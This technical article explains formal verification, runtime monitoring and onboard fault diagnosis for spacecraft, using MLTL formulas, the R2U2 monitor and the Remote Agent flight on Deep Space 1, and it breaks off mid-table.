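# Formal verification and runtime monitoring for anomaly detection in autonomous spacecraft and habitats

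## Detecting faults when help from Earth comes too late

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Runtime monitoring checks the system against those requirements while it operates. Engineers apply both to spacecraft and space habitats, which must often handle problems before anyone on Earth can help. Both methods start from a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Before launch, engineers check the design against the specification. In flight, a small program or circuit called a monitor compares the spacecraft's behaviour with the specification.

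An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what engineers expected. A fault is a defect in hardware, software or data that can cause an anomaly. An anomaly can also occur without a fault, as seems to have happened in July 2020, when the spacecraft carrying the Perseverance rover to Mars shut down everything except its essential systems. NDTV reported NASA's explanation that a part had probably run a little colder than expected in Earth's shadow. Temperatures returned to normal once the craft left the shadow. Engineers look for anomalies and faults in telemetry, the stream of sensor readings and status values that a spacecraft records and sends.

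### When people on Earth cannot step in

To override a spacecraft, an operator must wait for telemetry to reach Earth and for a command to travel back. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so the round trip takes 2.6 seconds. For Mars, L3Harris' *Millions of Miles from Home* (2026) gives an average distance of more than 140 million miles, or 225 million kilometres. At the speed of light, a signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance and 25 minutes for the round trip, which ranges from roughly 6 to 45 minutes as the planets move. Operators also need time to read the data, discuss it and agree on a command.

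Sometimes no signal gets through at all. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. In 2021 this left Perseverance and the helicopter Ingenuity out of contact for two weeks, according to Science Times' *NASA Perseverance Rover Sends Back Audio Video While Waiting for Ingenuity* (2021). Orbiters also lose contact for shorter periods whenever they pass behind their planet. Operators plan around such gaps, but an anomaly can begin during one. In December 2025 NASA's orbiter MAVEN came out from behind Mars in an unexpected spin, possibly on an altered orbit. NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025) reports that by 15 December every attempt to regain contact had failed, and engineers had only a small amount of tracking data for working out what had happened.

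Other events end before anyone on Earth could act, even over a perfect link. A landing on Mars takes around seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. At the average distance, the first sign of entry reaches Earth more than five minutes after the lander has landed or crashed. The Moon's shorter delay is still a problem, because a lander descending at 30 metres a second falls nearly 80 metres during one signal round trip.

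On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo had to fire its thrusters for 37 minutes to enter orbit around Mercury, with its antenna turned away from Earth. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* reports that when the signal returned, controllers found the craft in safe mode and the burn cut short. According to HeadTopics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, the burn had ended after 28 minutes, with 77 per cent of the planned change in speed. CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey* puts the time from the start of the manoeuvre to a confirmed orbit at six hours. Controllers could use that time to find out what had happened, but the signal delay, the loss of contact and the speed of events had kept them from intervening during the burn.

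### How ordinary fault protection works

Every spacecraft that has to survive such gaps carries onboard fault protection, also called FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery). The usual design is simple, and an incident on Perseverance on 30 October 2026 shows each of its steps.

Detection starts with a limit check. Software checks whether a reading, such as a battery voltage, a tank pressure or the time since a device last responded, is within a permitted range. For example, Perseverance's ultra-high-frequency radio, which relays most of the rover's data through orbiters, sends a regular ping, or "heartbeat", to the main computer. Discover's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* reports that these pings stopped at the end of the rover's working day.

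One missing ping means little, because a stray particle or a busy processor can spoil a single sample. A persistence counter therefore requires a run of bad readings before the computer responds. On Perseverance, the limit is 25 missing pings in a row, or about 100 seconds, and each ping received resets the counter to zero. This limit is a compromise between reacting quickly and avoiding false alarms. With a limit of two, the computer would have reacted after eight seconds, but also to every brief interruption. A limit of 250 would almost eliminate false alarms, but the rover could go nearly 17 minutes with a dead relay radio. That delay hardly matters for a parked rover, but it would matter a great deal if a thruster were stuck open.

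Isolation traces an anomaly to a particular unit. Many designs use a table that engineers filled in before launch, which lists, for example, a particular radio as the suspect if its pings stop. The same table determines the response. In this case, the computer switched to the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode, a minimal state in which a spacecraft maintains power, temperature and communication while it waits for instructions. The team on Earth brought the rover out of safe mode, began investigating the original radio and then discovered that the backup was transmitting at about half its expected output. NASA (2026) said on 19 November that the problem was still under investigation.

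The onboard system did not identify why the pings had stopped, and its design did not require it to. Switching radios restores the link if the old radio has failed or a connector on its side has come loose, but not if the fault is in the part of the computer that counts the pings. This sort of fault protection gives people on Earth time for diagnosis, which means inferring from observed behaviour the fault or faults that could have caused it.

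Fault protection software can itself fail. In November 2026 the company Starfish Space lost contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending a NASA-funded mission to inspect satellites. Boyle (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with its Otter spacecraft, ending satellite inspection mission*, attributes the loss to a glitch in the fault protection system.

### Where waiting is no answer

Safe mode rests on the assumption that nothing gets much worse while the craft waits, which is usually true in a stable orbit. Mars Odyssey, for example, lost the use of a reaction wheel in early November 2026 and stayed in orbit around Mars in safe mode until engineers brought it out.

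During a landing, a craft has no state in which it can wait safely between the top of the atmosphere and the ground. If it shuts down its engines, it hits the surface. BepiColombo came close to a similar failure while entering orbit around Mercury. ESA's definition of safe mode, reproduced in LBC's *Eight-year mission to Mercury 'on track' despite spacecraft software glitch*, is a protective state reached by "ceasing all non-essential activities", but during orbit insertion the burn is essential. Had the probe slowed too little, it would have flown past Mercury and carried on around the Sun. Ignacio Tanco, who heads the mission's operations, said that using fuel for a second attempt would have made a good science orbit hard to reach. LBC reports that the switch to safe mode interrupted the burn, while the account carried by HeadTopics puts the interruption first. The burn did not resume,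 and the probe ended up in a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one.

A habitat can wait for advice from Earth for a while, but not indefinitely. Its environmental control and life support system (ECLSS) keeps air and water usable. If the unit that removes carbon dioxide stops and the system waits for advice, the gas builds up as the crew breathe. A habitat's minimal state therefore has to keep fans, pumps and valves running in some reduced form, and choosing the right form requires some idea of what has failed. The crew can work this out when the ground cannot, provided they are aboard, awake and able to understand the alarm.

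This is why NASA's current work goes beyond counters and swaps. Claridge, Patterson and colleagues, in *Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Detecting Anomalies*, a 2026 paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), divide onboard health management into five functions:

1. detection of an anomaly;
2. isolation, which locates its origin within the system;
3. diagnosis, which identifies its cause;
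4. prognosis, which predicts how it will develop;
5. response.

One study considers fault detection for Endurance, a proposed rover that would drive thousands of kilometres across the far side of the Moon over several years. Threshold rules take little compute and are easy to interpret, but a rule that covers one component may miss a problem spread over several until one of them crosses its own limit. Reconciling the rules also takes more work as the number of components grows, and the study's test rover had 332 telemetry channels for mobility alone. The study proposes adding detectors that learn what is normal from training data instead of relying on a written specification. Its prototypes detect and isolate faults but do not diagnose them, which is the function a habitat most needs.

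Other engineers at JPL have put diagnosis into the control loop, so far in simulation. Their test case is an attitude control system, which points the spacecraft and has redundant sensors and actuators. Software called MONSID compares the system with a model of its hardware and infers which units have failed. A second program then checks whether enough working units remain to keep control. If not, it moves the craft to a less demanding mode, so the craft keeps operating with reduced ability.

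How well these methods can work depends on decisions that designers make years earlier. NASA engineers acknowledge in *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, which the agency published in August 2026, that fault management often enters a project only after the team has designed the normal system. NASA paid the company Qualtech Systems to derive fault analyses directly from the design model, and the company tried this on HelioSwarm, a planned group of nine spacecraft that will study the solar wind. One analysis traces the effects of each part's failure. Another, the fault tree, works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that would produce it. The results included advice on where to place sensors, which affects diagnosability, the ability to distinguish a fault from its absence using the available observations.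 If a necessary sensor is missing, software cannot make the fault diagnosable after launch.

### Proof, model checking, testing and runtime verification

Suppose engineers require that whenever a heater is on, the tank it serves soon be warm. They can check this in several ways, but each can miss some faults.

In a proof, engineers describe the system in logical formulas and derive the requirement from them. The result holds in every case the formulas allow, even if that includes infinitely many starting temperatures. It gives no assurance about anything the formulas leave out. If the engineers assume full voltage at the heater, for example, the proof doesn't apply when the battery is weak. Theorem proving also takes expertise. *Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, summarises a survey of research on autonomous robots published between 2007 and 2018, in which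 theorem proving appears three times and model checking 32 times.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for violations of a specification. Engineers describe the heater, its controller and the tank as states with transitions between them. When the program finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that leads there, which is often as useful as a bug report. Large systems are difficult to check because even ten components with ten states each allow ten billion combinations. To keep the search feasible, engineers simplify the model, for example by reducing temperature to "cold" or "warm" and a clock to a handful of phases. The search then misses any defect that depends on the discarded detail. It also misses mistakes made in turning the model into flight code, a step that Cardoso and colleagues list among the field's open limitations.

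Engineers can test the real code, perhaps on the real hardware and so with the real timing, but they learn only about the runs they try. BepiColombo's burn illustrates this limit, though the details come from press accounts of an unfinished investigation. The cause was a timing mismatch between the guidance software and the thruster controls, and ESA later put the chance of its happening at one in six. If every test run carried the same independent chance, five runs in a row would still be clean 40 per cent of the time, and ten runs 16 per cent. Seeing the problem beforehand is not enough either. The mismatch had been among the simulated scenarios, but the team had not used it in training runs.

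Runtime verification checks the current execution of a system against a formal specification. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, point to two advantages over model checking. A monitor follows a single path, so it avoids the combinatorial explosion. It also needs no model of the system, provided that it can see the relevant events, so engineers can use it on components whose inner workings nobody has described. The monitor observes real hardware under real conditions, but engineers learn nothing about other executions or the rest of the current one. A monitor may also reach its result too late for a response. It checks only the signals it receives, so a temperature sensor stuck at "warm" would satisfy the heater rule whatever the actual temperature.

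These methods are more effective together, as Cardoso and colleagues argue. One useful approach is to prove before launch that the controller works if certain assumptions hold, and then have a monitor check those assumptions in flight. For example, a monitor could easily detect the weak battery that made the proof fail.

### Mission-time linear temporal logic

"Soon" is too vague for a proof or a monitor, so NASA teams have often used mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) instead, in which "always" and "eventually" have finite time bounds.

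An MLTL formula is true or false of a trace, a finite sequence of samples. Each sample records which basic statements, such as "heater on" or "warm", are true at that moment. Write π for a trace, |π| for its number of samples, and π(i) for what remains of it from sample i onwards, counting from zero. A basic statement is true of a trace if it is true in the first sample, and it is false of an empty trace. Formulas combine basic statements with "not", "and" and "or", and with four temporal operators. Each operator has an interval [a,b] of whole numbers, where 0 ≤ a ≤ b. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL*, define them in this way:

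- eventually[a,b] φ is true of π if |π| > a and φ is true of π(i) for at least one i from a to b.
- always[a,b] φ is true of π if |π| ≤ a, or if φ is true of π(i) for every i from a to b.
- φ until[a,b] ψ is true of π if |π| > a, ψ is true of π(i) for some i from a to b, and φ is true of π(j) for every j from a to i − 1.
- φ release[a,b] ψ is true of π if |π| ≤ a, or if ψ is true of π(i) for every i from a to b, or if ψ holds from a up to and including some point in the interval at which φ holds as well.

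"φ implies ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ". The intervals are counted in steps of one sample each, and the engineers decide how long a step lasts.

With one sample a second, the heater requirement becomes

always[0,5] (heater on implies eventually[0,2] warm).

The formula requires that if the heater is on at any of the six samples from 0 to 5, the tank is warm at that sample or at one of the next two. The last of these six checks starts at second 5 and may need data up to second 7, so eight samples are always enough. Here is an eight-sample trace.

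| Second | Heater on | Warm | Check that starts here | MLTL value of the trace so far | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | true, at second 0 | true | not yet known |
| 1 | yes | no | true, at second 3 | false | not yet known |
| 2 | yes | no | true, at second 3 | false | not yet known |
| 3 | no | yes | true, at second 3 | true | not yet known |
| 4 | no | yes | true, at second 4 | true | not yet known |
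| 5 | yes | no | true, at second 7 | false | not yet known |
| 6 | yes | no | none | false | not yet known |
| 7 | no | yes | none | true | true |

At second 0 the heater is off, so that check passes at once. At second 1 the heater is on and the tank is cold, so the check stays open until the warm reading at second 3, which also settles the check from second 2. The check from second 5 passes only at the last sample. The heater is also on at second 6, but the outer interval has ended by then, so no check begins.

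If one entry changes so that the tank is cold at second 3, the check from second 1 runs out of time, and the whole formula is false at second 3, whatever the later samples contain. This formula can be shown false as early as second 2, if the heater is on from the start and the tank stays cold, but it can't be shown true before second 5.

### Verdicts, and properties that never get one

The two right-hand columns of the table differ for most of the trace. The MLTL definition assigns true or false to every finite trace, including one that is still in progress. If it is applied after each sample, the value changes from true to false and back twice. At seconds 1 and 2 it is false because no warm sample has arrived yet, although one could still arrive in time. A monitor that reported these values would raise two alarms about a heater that met its requirement throughout.

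Designers of monitors therefore allow a verdict, which is a monitor's output for a specification at a given time, to be true, false or not yet known. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give the exact rule in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, building on earlier work by Bauer and others. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the observed samples satisfies the formula, false if no continuation does, and not yet known otherwise. Amjad and colleagues stress that "not yet known" means only that there is no answer so far, and is not a third kind of truth. No later sample can overturn a verdict of true or false.

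Under the rule, a monitor that works out a verdict for each part of a formula and then combines them can report "not yet known" for longer than it has to. For example, "eventually a, or eventually not a" is true before the first sample arrives, since any first sample satisfies one half or the other, but the verdict on each half by itself is not yet known.

A runtime monitor can never reach a verdict on some properties. The standard example, which Amara and colleagues use, is that every request is eventually granted, with no deadline. After any finite record of requests and grants, the property could still turn out either way. It holds if every outstanding request is granted and no new one arrives, and it fails if a new request arrives and is never granted. The verdict therefore stays at "not yet known" however long the monitor runs. A model checker can settle the same property before launch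 because it analyzes a complete model of the system, without waiting to see what happens.

A property is monitorable, in Amara and colleagues' sense, if some monitor can detect all its violations or all its satisfactions. Many properties allow only one of the two. A monitor can detect a violation of "the craft never enters a forbidden state", but no finite observation can confirm that the property holds. For "the antenna eventually deploys", a finite observation can confirm the property but not refute it. Adding a deadline makes this kind of property refutable. For example, if a grant must follow every request within five time units, a single late grant violates the property. In MLTL every temporal operator has an upper bound, so each formula has a last sample that can affect it, and the monitor can always reach a verdict by then. For the heater formula that sample is 5 + 2 = 7. In flight,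 engineers usually want the rule to hold all the time and not just during six seconds, so a monitor such as R2U2, the engine for which researchers first named MLTL, evaluates the formula again from each new sample.

The drawback of bounds is that someone has to choose them. If a healthy heater needs three seconds on a cold day, a two-second deadline produces a verdict of false even though nothing is broken. The cold part caused a similar false alarm on the way to Mars in 2020.

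### Four questions about an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm or a spacecraft reconfigures itself, people want an explanation, but they may mean different things by that.

A monitor with a formal specification is most useful for identifying which rule the behaviour broke. For the cold tank above, the complete answer is the formula, the check that began at second 1, and the cold samples at seconds 1, 2 and 3. For Perseverance, it is 25 missing pings in a row. A learned detector has no written rule to cite. At best, its designers can identify which telemetry channels contributed most to the alarm, which, as Claridge and colleagues observe, may hint at where a fault lies.

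A dead heater, a broken wire, a failed temperature sensor and an unusually cold environment would all break the heater rule in the same way, so the monitor's verdict can't show which one occurred. Measuring the heater's current might help, because if current flows normally, the wire is probably sound. Identifying the fault therefore depends on a model of what each fault would look like and on whether the craft has the sensors to tell them apart. NASA could immediately name the rule that triggered Perseverance's radio swap, but nearly three weeks later it was still looking for the fault.

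When a system follows a simple table of responses, the explanation for its action is short. For example, it swapped radios because a counter reached the limit that engineers had set to trigger the swap. Explaining a planner's choice among several options takes longer, because the explanation must include the goals it pursued and the alternatives it rejected. Cardoso and colleagues see a practical use for software agents that can give reasons for their choices, as evidence for certification and public trust. However, an agent can report its reasons correctly even when they rest on a wrong diagnosis.

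*Why does the rule or model deserve trust?* This question concerns the people who wrote the specification more than the spacecraft. It covers why they chose numbers such as 25 pings or two seconds, whether the formula expresses what the engineer meant, and whether the monitor computes the formula correctly. Unlike the other three questions, it is answered with proofs, tests, flight history, and reviews of the requirement by people who understand heaters. Even the mathematics needs checking. When Kosaian and colleagues rebuilt the theory of MLTL in a proof assistant, a program that accepts only complete formal proofs, they found and repaired several errors and gaps in the published arguments for one of its standard algorithms.

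## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: model checking before flight and a deadlock in flight

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run much of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft the agency had launched seven months earlier to test new technology, including an ion engine. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built Remote Agent to plan the craft's activities, carry them out and deal with faults. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the flight as the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space. Remote Agent searched and reasoned over hand-written models rather than learning from data.

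Controllers usually send a spacecraft a list of timed commands, but Remote Agent accepted goals. The team's own report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

### Planner, executive and diagnosis engine

The planner turned these goals into a schedule that followed flight rules such as "no pictures while the engine is running". Working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, and taking those pictures required turning the craft. The later published version of *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, reports that a plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

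The executive broke each activity down into commands and sent them, often working on several activities at once. To take navigation images, for example, it commanded a series of snapshots and kept checking that the camera was still on.

The third program, Livingstone, monitored the commands and sensor readings and inferred which parts of the hardware were working. When something failed, the executive requested a remedy from Livingstone and tried it. If no remedy worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the craft on standby and requested a new plan from the planner that accounted for the failure. The team demonstrated this in flight by feeding Remote Agent false readings indicating that the camera's power switch was stuck on. The planner then produced a plan that left the camera on.

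Remote Agent worked out its response to a fault instead of looking it up in a table, as ordinary fault protection does. The ordinary fault protection stayed in place underneath and could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than those of the ordinary protection so that it would have the first chance to respond.

### What SPIN found in 1997

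Software that runs several tasks at once is hard to test because a bug may appear only when the processor switches tasks between two particular instructions, and the programmer does not control when it switches. Testers can run the program for weeks without triggering the bug. A model checker can try every order in which the tasks' steps might interleave.

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at Ames applied the SPIN model checker to the part of the executive that keeps tasks from interfering with one another. One task might need the camera on while another tries to turn it off, so each task must first lock the property it needs, such as "camera on", in a shared table. A separate database records what is true aboard the craft. If a locked property stops being true, the executive has to interrupt the tasks that depend on it. A background task called the daemon handles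 this. It sleeps until the table or the database changes, then compares the two.

The group rewrote the code by hand from LISP into PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and limited the model to a few tasks and properties. About 3,000 lines of LISP became 500 lines of PROMELA. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, but a typical search took at most 20 seconds and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

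The group simplified the code by judgement, without proving that the small model preserved the large program's errors. Finding no errors with SPIN would therefore have been weak evidence that the executive was sound. The errors SPIN did find were easier to trust because the group could check for each one in the LISP code, and they found all of them there.

SPIN checked the model against two requirements. One was that a task must release all its locks before it ends. The other was that whenever a locked property breaks, the tasks relying on it must eventually stop, which the group wrote as

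always (property broken implies eventually tasks informed).

This "eventually" has no deadline, so the formula suits a model checker but not a monitor.

The search found five errors. The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but the detailed account lists four, plus a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice. One of the four violated the requirement about locks. The programmers had ensured that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but had not covered interruptions during the release itself.

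The other three broke the requirement about stopping tasks. In one of them, the daemon checked the table, found it consistent and confirmed that no new event had arrived. A property then broke just before the daemon went to sleep, so the daemon missed the problem. The group suggested fixing this by putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another task. According to Havelund and colleagues, Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found the errors any other way.

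### The deadlock, step by step

On 17 May 1999, at 11:04 Pacific time, telemetry confirmed that Remote Agent had taken control. It took pictures, replanned around the simulated switch fault and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that it had not turned the engine off. The craft was healthy and Remote Agent was still running but was no longer carrying out the plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run. By late afternoon they had found the cause in the executive's code.

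Two tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. A signal wakes a task only if the task is already waiting, so each event has a counter that goes up by one with every signal. Before a task waits, it compares the counter with the value it noted last time. If the two differ, a signal has already arrived and the task carries on without waiting.

Havelund and colleagues print the code of one task and describe how the other depends on it. The steps below are based on that code and description, with made-up counter values. The first task waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, and the second waits for event 2 and then signals event 1.

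| Step | First task | Second task | Counter for event 1 | Value the first task noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares the two values, finds them equal and is about to wait | ready to run | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | paused | signals event 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | paused | finds no new signal for event 2 and waits for one | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | resumes and waits for event 1 | waiting | 5 | 4 |

After step 4 neither task can run again. The deadlock happens only if the processor switches tasks between the comparison and the wait. If it had switched just before the comparison, the first task would have found 5 instead of 4 and continued. If it had switched after the first task began to wait, the signal would have woken that task.

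That gap had caused no trouble in more than 300 hours of system-level ground testing on JPL's flight testbed. Bernard and colleagues report that the same code had already run thousands of times without a deadlock. The timing of task switches depends on the operating system and whatever else is running, so it could differ in flight.

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because it had had little testing and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Changes had been handled similarly before the flight, when a review board turned down six of the last ten requests, since every fix meant repeating tests and there was less and less time for them. The team designed a new six-hour run overnight and flew it on Friday 21 May with the flawed code still aboard. By the team's count, the first run had achieved about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives,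 and the second achieved the rest.

### Why the earlier check had not covered it

The error had the same form as the one in the daemon, a gap between a comparison and a wait, but it was in a different part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis had ended. The Ames group had also set out only to learn whether model checking worked on this kind of software, and they lacked the staff to verify the whole executive.

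Remote Agent's own tests had a related weakness. The team focused on testing the spacecraft models, and only incidentally tested the general-purpose programs that used them. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended formally verifying those programs. Formal verification is expensive, but the programs stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions can share the cost.

During the week of the flight, the Ames group offered to help. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without revealing where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to find it before the team returned on Monday. The group knew only that the failure involved a "handshake" between a planner process and an executive process.

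They split into two teams. The first read the code on Friday and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday it gave them to the second team and explained how the code worked, without hinting at the suspected error. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code and by Sunday morning had written a small model of it in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated the model into PROMELA, and SPIN found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

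Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which considerably narrowed their search of the executive. Once they suspected a particular error, they needed only about two hours to reduce the code to a model small enough for SPIN. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a few hundred lines of code, but much weaker evidence that the group would have found the error without the earlier case.

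The Java model also shows how much model checking depends on how a program is simplified. The real counter could grow without limit, giving SPIN endless states to explore, so the team made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. With this counter, a task that misses exactly three signals detects no change. That did no harm here, but nobody had proved that the simplification was safe. The group later used a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts about them, such as "the two values are equal". The tool used an automatic logic checker to ensure that the simplified program still covered everything the original could do.

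### How Livingstone inferred a fault

Livingstone used a model of the hardware. For each type of component, engineers listed its modes, the ways it can work or fail, and described in broad terms how it behaves in each. A valve might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Other software reduced the sensor readings to similarly broad categories, such as "high" or "zero". With every command, Livingstone predicted what the readings should be. If the actual readings differed, at least one of its assumptions about the components had to be wrong, so it searched for the most likely combination of modes that matched the readings.

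Suppose a valve feeds fuel to a thruster that always works, and a sensor in the pipe reports "flow" or "no flow". In a million attempts to open the valve, the valve sticks closed 1,000 times and the sensor is stuck at "no flow" 5,000 times, independently of each other. These figures are invented.

| Valve | Flow sensor | Cases in a million | Predicted reading | Does the craft turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
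| works | works | 994,005 | flow | yes |
| works | stuck | 4,995 | no flow | yes |
| stuck closed | works | 995 | no flow | no |
| stuck closed | stuck | 5 | no flow | no |

The executive sends the command to open the valve, and the sensor reports "no flow". The assumptions "the valve works" and "the sensor works" cannot both be true, which is called a conflict. The search skips every combination that contains both assumptions, regardless of the state of the rest of the spacecraft, and tries the others in order of likelihood. It tries a stuck sensor first, because that accounts for 4,995 of the 5,995 remaining cases, or 83 per cent.

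The craft's movement provides a second observation. If the craft turns, fuel must be reaching the thruster, so the sensor is at fault. If it does not turn, that also rules out a stuck sensor with a working valve. The most likely remaining explanation is a stuck valve with a working sensor, which accounts for 995 of the last 1,000 cases.

On a real spacecraft, skipping whole groups of combinations is essential. Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 had 12 power switches with seven modes each and 12 switch sensors with four modes each. These alone allow more than 200 quadrillion combinations.

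Livingstone made this kind of distinction in flight, though only for simulated faults. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how it correctly attributed one fault to a sensor and another to a device. Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, compared the problem to a car's engine warning light, which may mean a bad engine or a bad sensor. In a third case, a thruster appeared to be stuck off. From the error in the craft's orientation, Livingstone could narrow the fault to a pair of valves but could not determine which had stuck. The executive could still act because a single change of control mode would compensate for either.

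This kind of diagnosis is fairly easy to explain because an engineer can see the prediction, the reading that contradicted it and the failures that would account for the difference. On the ground, a display called Stanley coloured each component by its inferred state, and clicking on an alert opened the diagram at the failed part. However, the explanation could only distinguish causes that were in the model. A switch can stick because its driver circuit has failed or because a large current has welded it shut, but the engineers left that difference out of the model if the remedy was the same.

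### Faults that were not in the model

Bernard and colleagues point out that Livingstone's search was complete, so it would find every explanation the model allowed. It could not identify faults that the engineers had left out of the model. In the valve example, suppose the fuel tank is empty. The sensor reports "no flow" and the craft does not turn, exactly as with a stuck valve. If the model has no "empty" mode for the tank, Livingstone diagnoses a stuck valve, with apparent odds of 995 to 5, and the executive may then waste time trying to free it.

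The engineers partly allowed for this by giving most components an "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour. If no other mode fits, Livingstone can at least report that a component has failed in an unforeseen way. But the "unknown" mode predicts nothing, so it gives little help in choosing a remedy. Livingstone also uses it only when no known mode fits, and one does fit in the case of the empty tank.

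Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 deliberately omitted failures of the three power buses, which distribute electricity, because the engineers considered such a failure too unlikely and too fatal to be worth diagnosing. If a bus had failed, Livingstone would have had to attribute the effects to other parts. The model covered hardware such as switches and thrusters but not the executive's own tasks, so Livingstone could not diagnose the deadlock either. People diagnosed it from telemetry and the source code.

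Livingstone also depended on receiving its data. During the second run, a message about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, and from then on Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no damage, and Bernard and colleagues write that resending the readings regularly would have prevented it. The team had known about this weakness but considered fixing it outside the scope of the experiment.

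After the flight, the developers built a version of Livingstone that tracks several likely states at once. If new readings contradict all of them, it searches back through the earlier commands for a less likely series of failures that fits the readings. MONSID, the software in JPL's attitude control simulation, uses the same basic approach. A prototype for the Gateway lunar station combines diagnosis with a planner, as Remote Agent did.

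## Runtime monitors on a humanoid robot, a sounding rocket and a CubeSat

On Deep Space 1, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine. A runtime monitor could have detected this on board with a single rule, such as requiring the engine to be off within a minute of the planned time. The monitor would have needed the plan's timing and the engine's status but no knowledge of the executive's code, so it could not have identified the deadlock.

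The monitor R2U2 checks MLTL rules of this kind. Its name stands for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. In *R2U2*, Rozier and Schumann (2017) treat the three adjectives as design requirements. Realizable means that engineers can express real requirements in it and run it on the computer they have. Responsive means that it delivers each verdict within a time known in advance. Unobtrusive means that it does not disturb the system it observes. On a drone that already had its flight certificate, for example, R2U2 could only read from the data bus. Researchers have since tried it on a humanoid robot, a student rocket and a small satellite, and have begun preparing it for work such as managing the Gateway lunar station.

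### From sensor readings to verdicts

R2U2 first turns sensor readings into propositions, statements that are true or false at each time step. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues describe a small circuit that does this. It multiplies each of two sensor values by its own adjustable number, adds the results and compares the sum with a third number. If the three numbers are 1, −1 and 1 and the comparison is "greater than", the proposition is true whenever the first sensor reads more than one unit above the second.

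A compiler then breaks the formula down into a tree of observers, each of which handles one operator. Take the heater rule again:

always[0,5] (heater on implies eventually[0,2] warm).

"Implies" can be written using "not" and "or", so the tree needs observers for "not", "or", "eventually" and "always", plus an entry point each for "heater on" and "warm". Each observer reads the verdicts of the observers below it and passes its own verdict up with a time stamp. The pair (true, 3) means that the verdict is "true" for every second after the previous time stamp, up to and including second 3.

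This is what the observers pass on for the eight-sample heater trace used earlier. A dash means an observer has nothing new to pass on.

| Second | Heater on | Warm | "not heater on" | "eventually[0,2] warm" | "or" | "always[0,5]" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | (true, 0) | – | (true, 0) | – |
| 1 | yes | no | (false, 1) | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | no | (false, 2) | (false, 0) | – | – |
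| 3 | no | yes | (true, 3) | (true, 3) | (true, 3) | – |
| 4 | no | yes | (true, 4) | (true, 4) | (true, 4) | – |
| 5 | yes | no | (false, 5) | – | – | – |
| 6 | yes | no | (false, 6) | – | – | – |
| 7 | no | yes | (true, 7) | (true, 7) | (true, 7) | (true, 2) |

The pair (true, 3) from "or" covers seconds 1 to 3, because the warm reading settles all three checks at once.

The "always" observer only has to store the time when the current run of passed checks began. At second 7, every check from 0 to 7 has passed, so the rule holds for the windows that start at seconds 0, 1 and 2, and the single pair (true, 2) covers all three. If a check had failed, the observer would have immediately output "false" for every window that included it.

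Rozier and Schumann pair each of these observers with a second one that outputs true, false or "maybe" at every step. For the window that starts at second 0, the second observer would output "maybe" from second 0 to second 6. This regular output lets engineers distinguish a monitor that is waiting for data from one that has stopped.

### Calculating the memory before launch

Verdicts that arrive early wait in a queue until the matching verdicts arrive from the other branch of the tree. If a queue is too short, new verdicts overwrite old ones before the next observer reads them. MLTL's time bounds let engineers calculate the necessary queue length before launch.

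They start with the shortest and longest time that each observer may need to reach a verdict. A sensor reading is available at once, and "not" adds no delay. "Always" and "eventually" add their lower bound to the shortest delay and their upper bound to the longest. "And" and "or" take the smaller of their inputs' shortest delays and the larger of their longest delays. For observers that feed the same parent, called siblings, Kempa and colleagues then use this formula:

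queue length = max(longest delay of any sibling − own shortest delay, 0) + 1

An observer without siblings needs one slot. For the heater rule, the calculation gives these results:

| Observer | Shortest delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Queue length |
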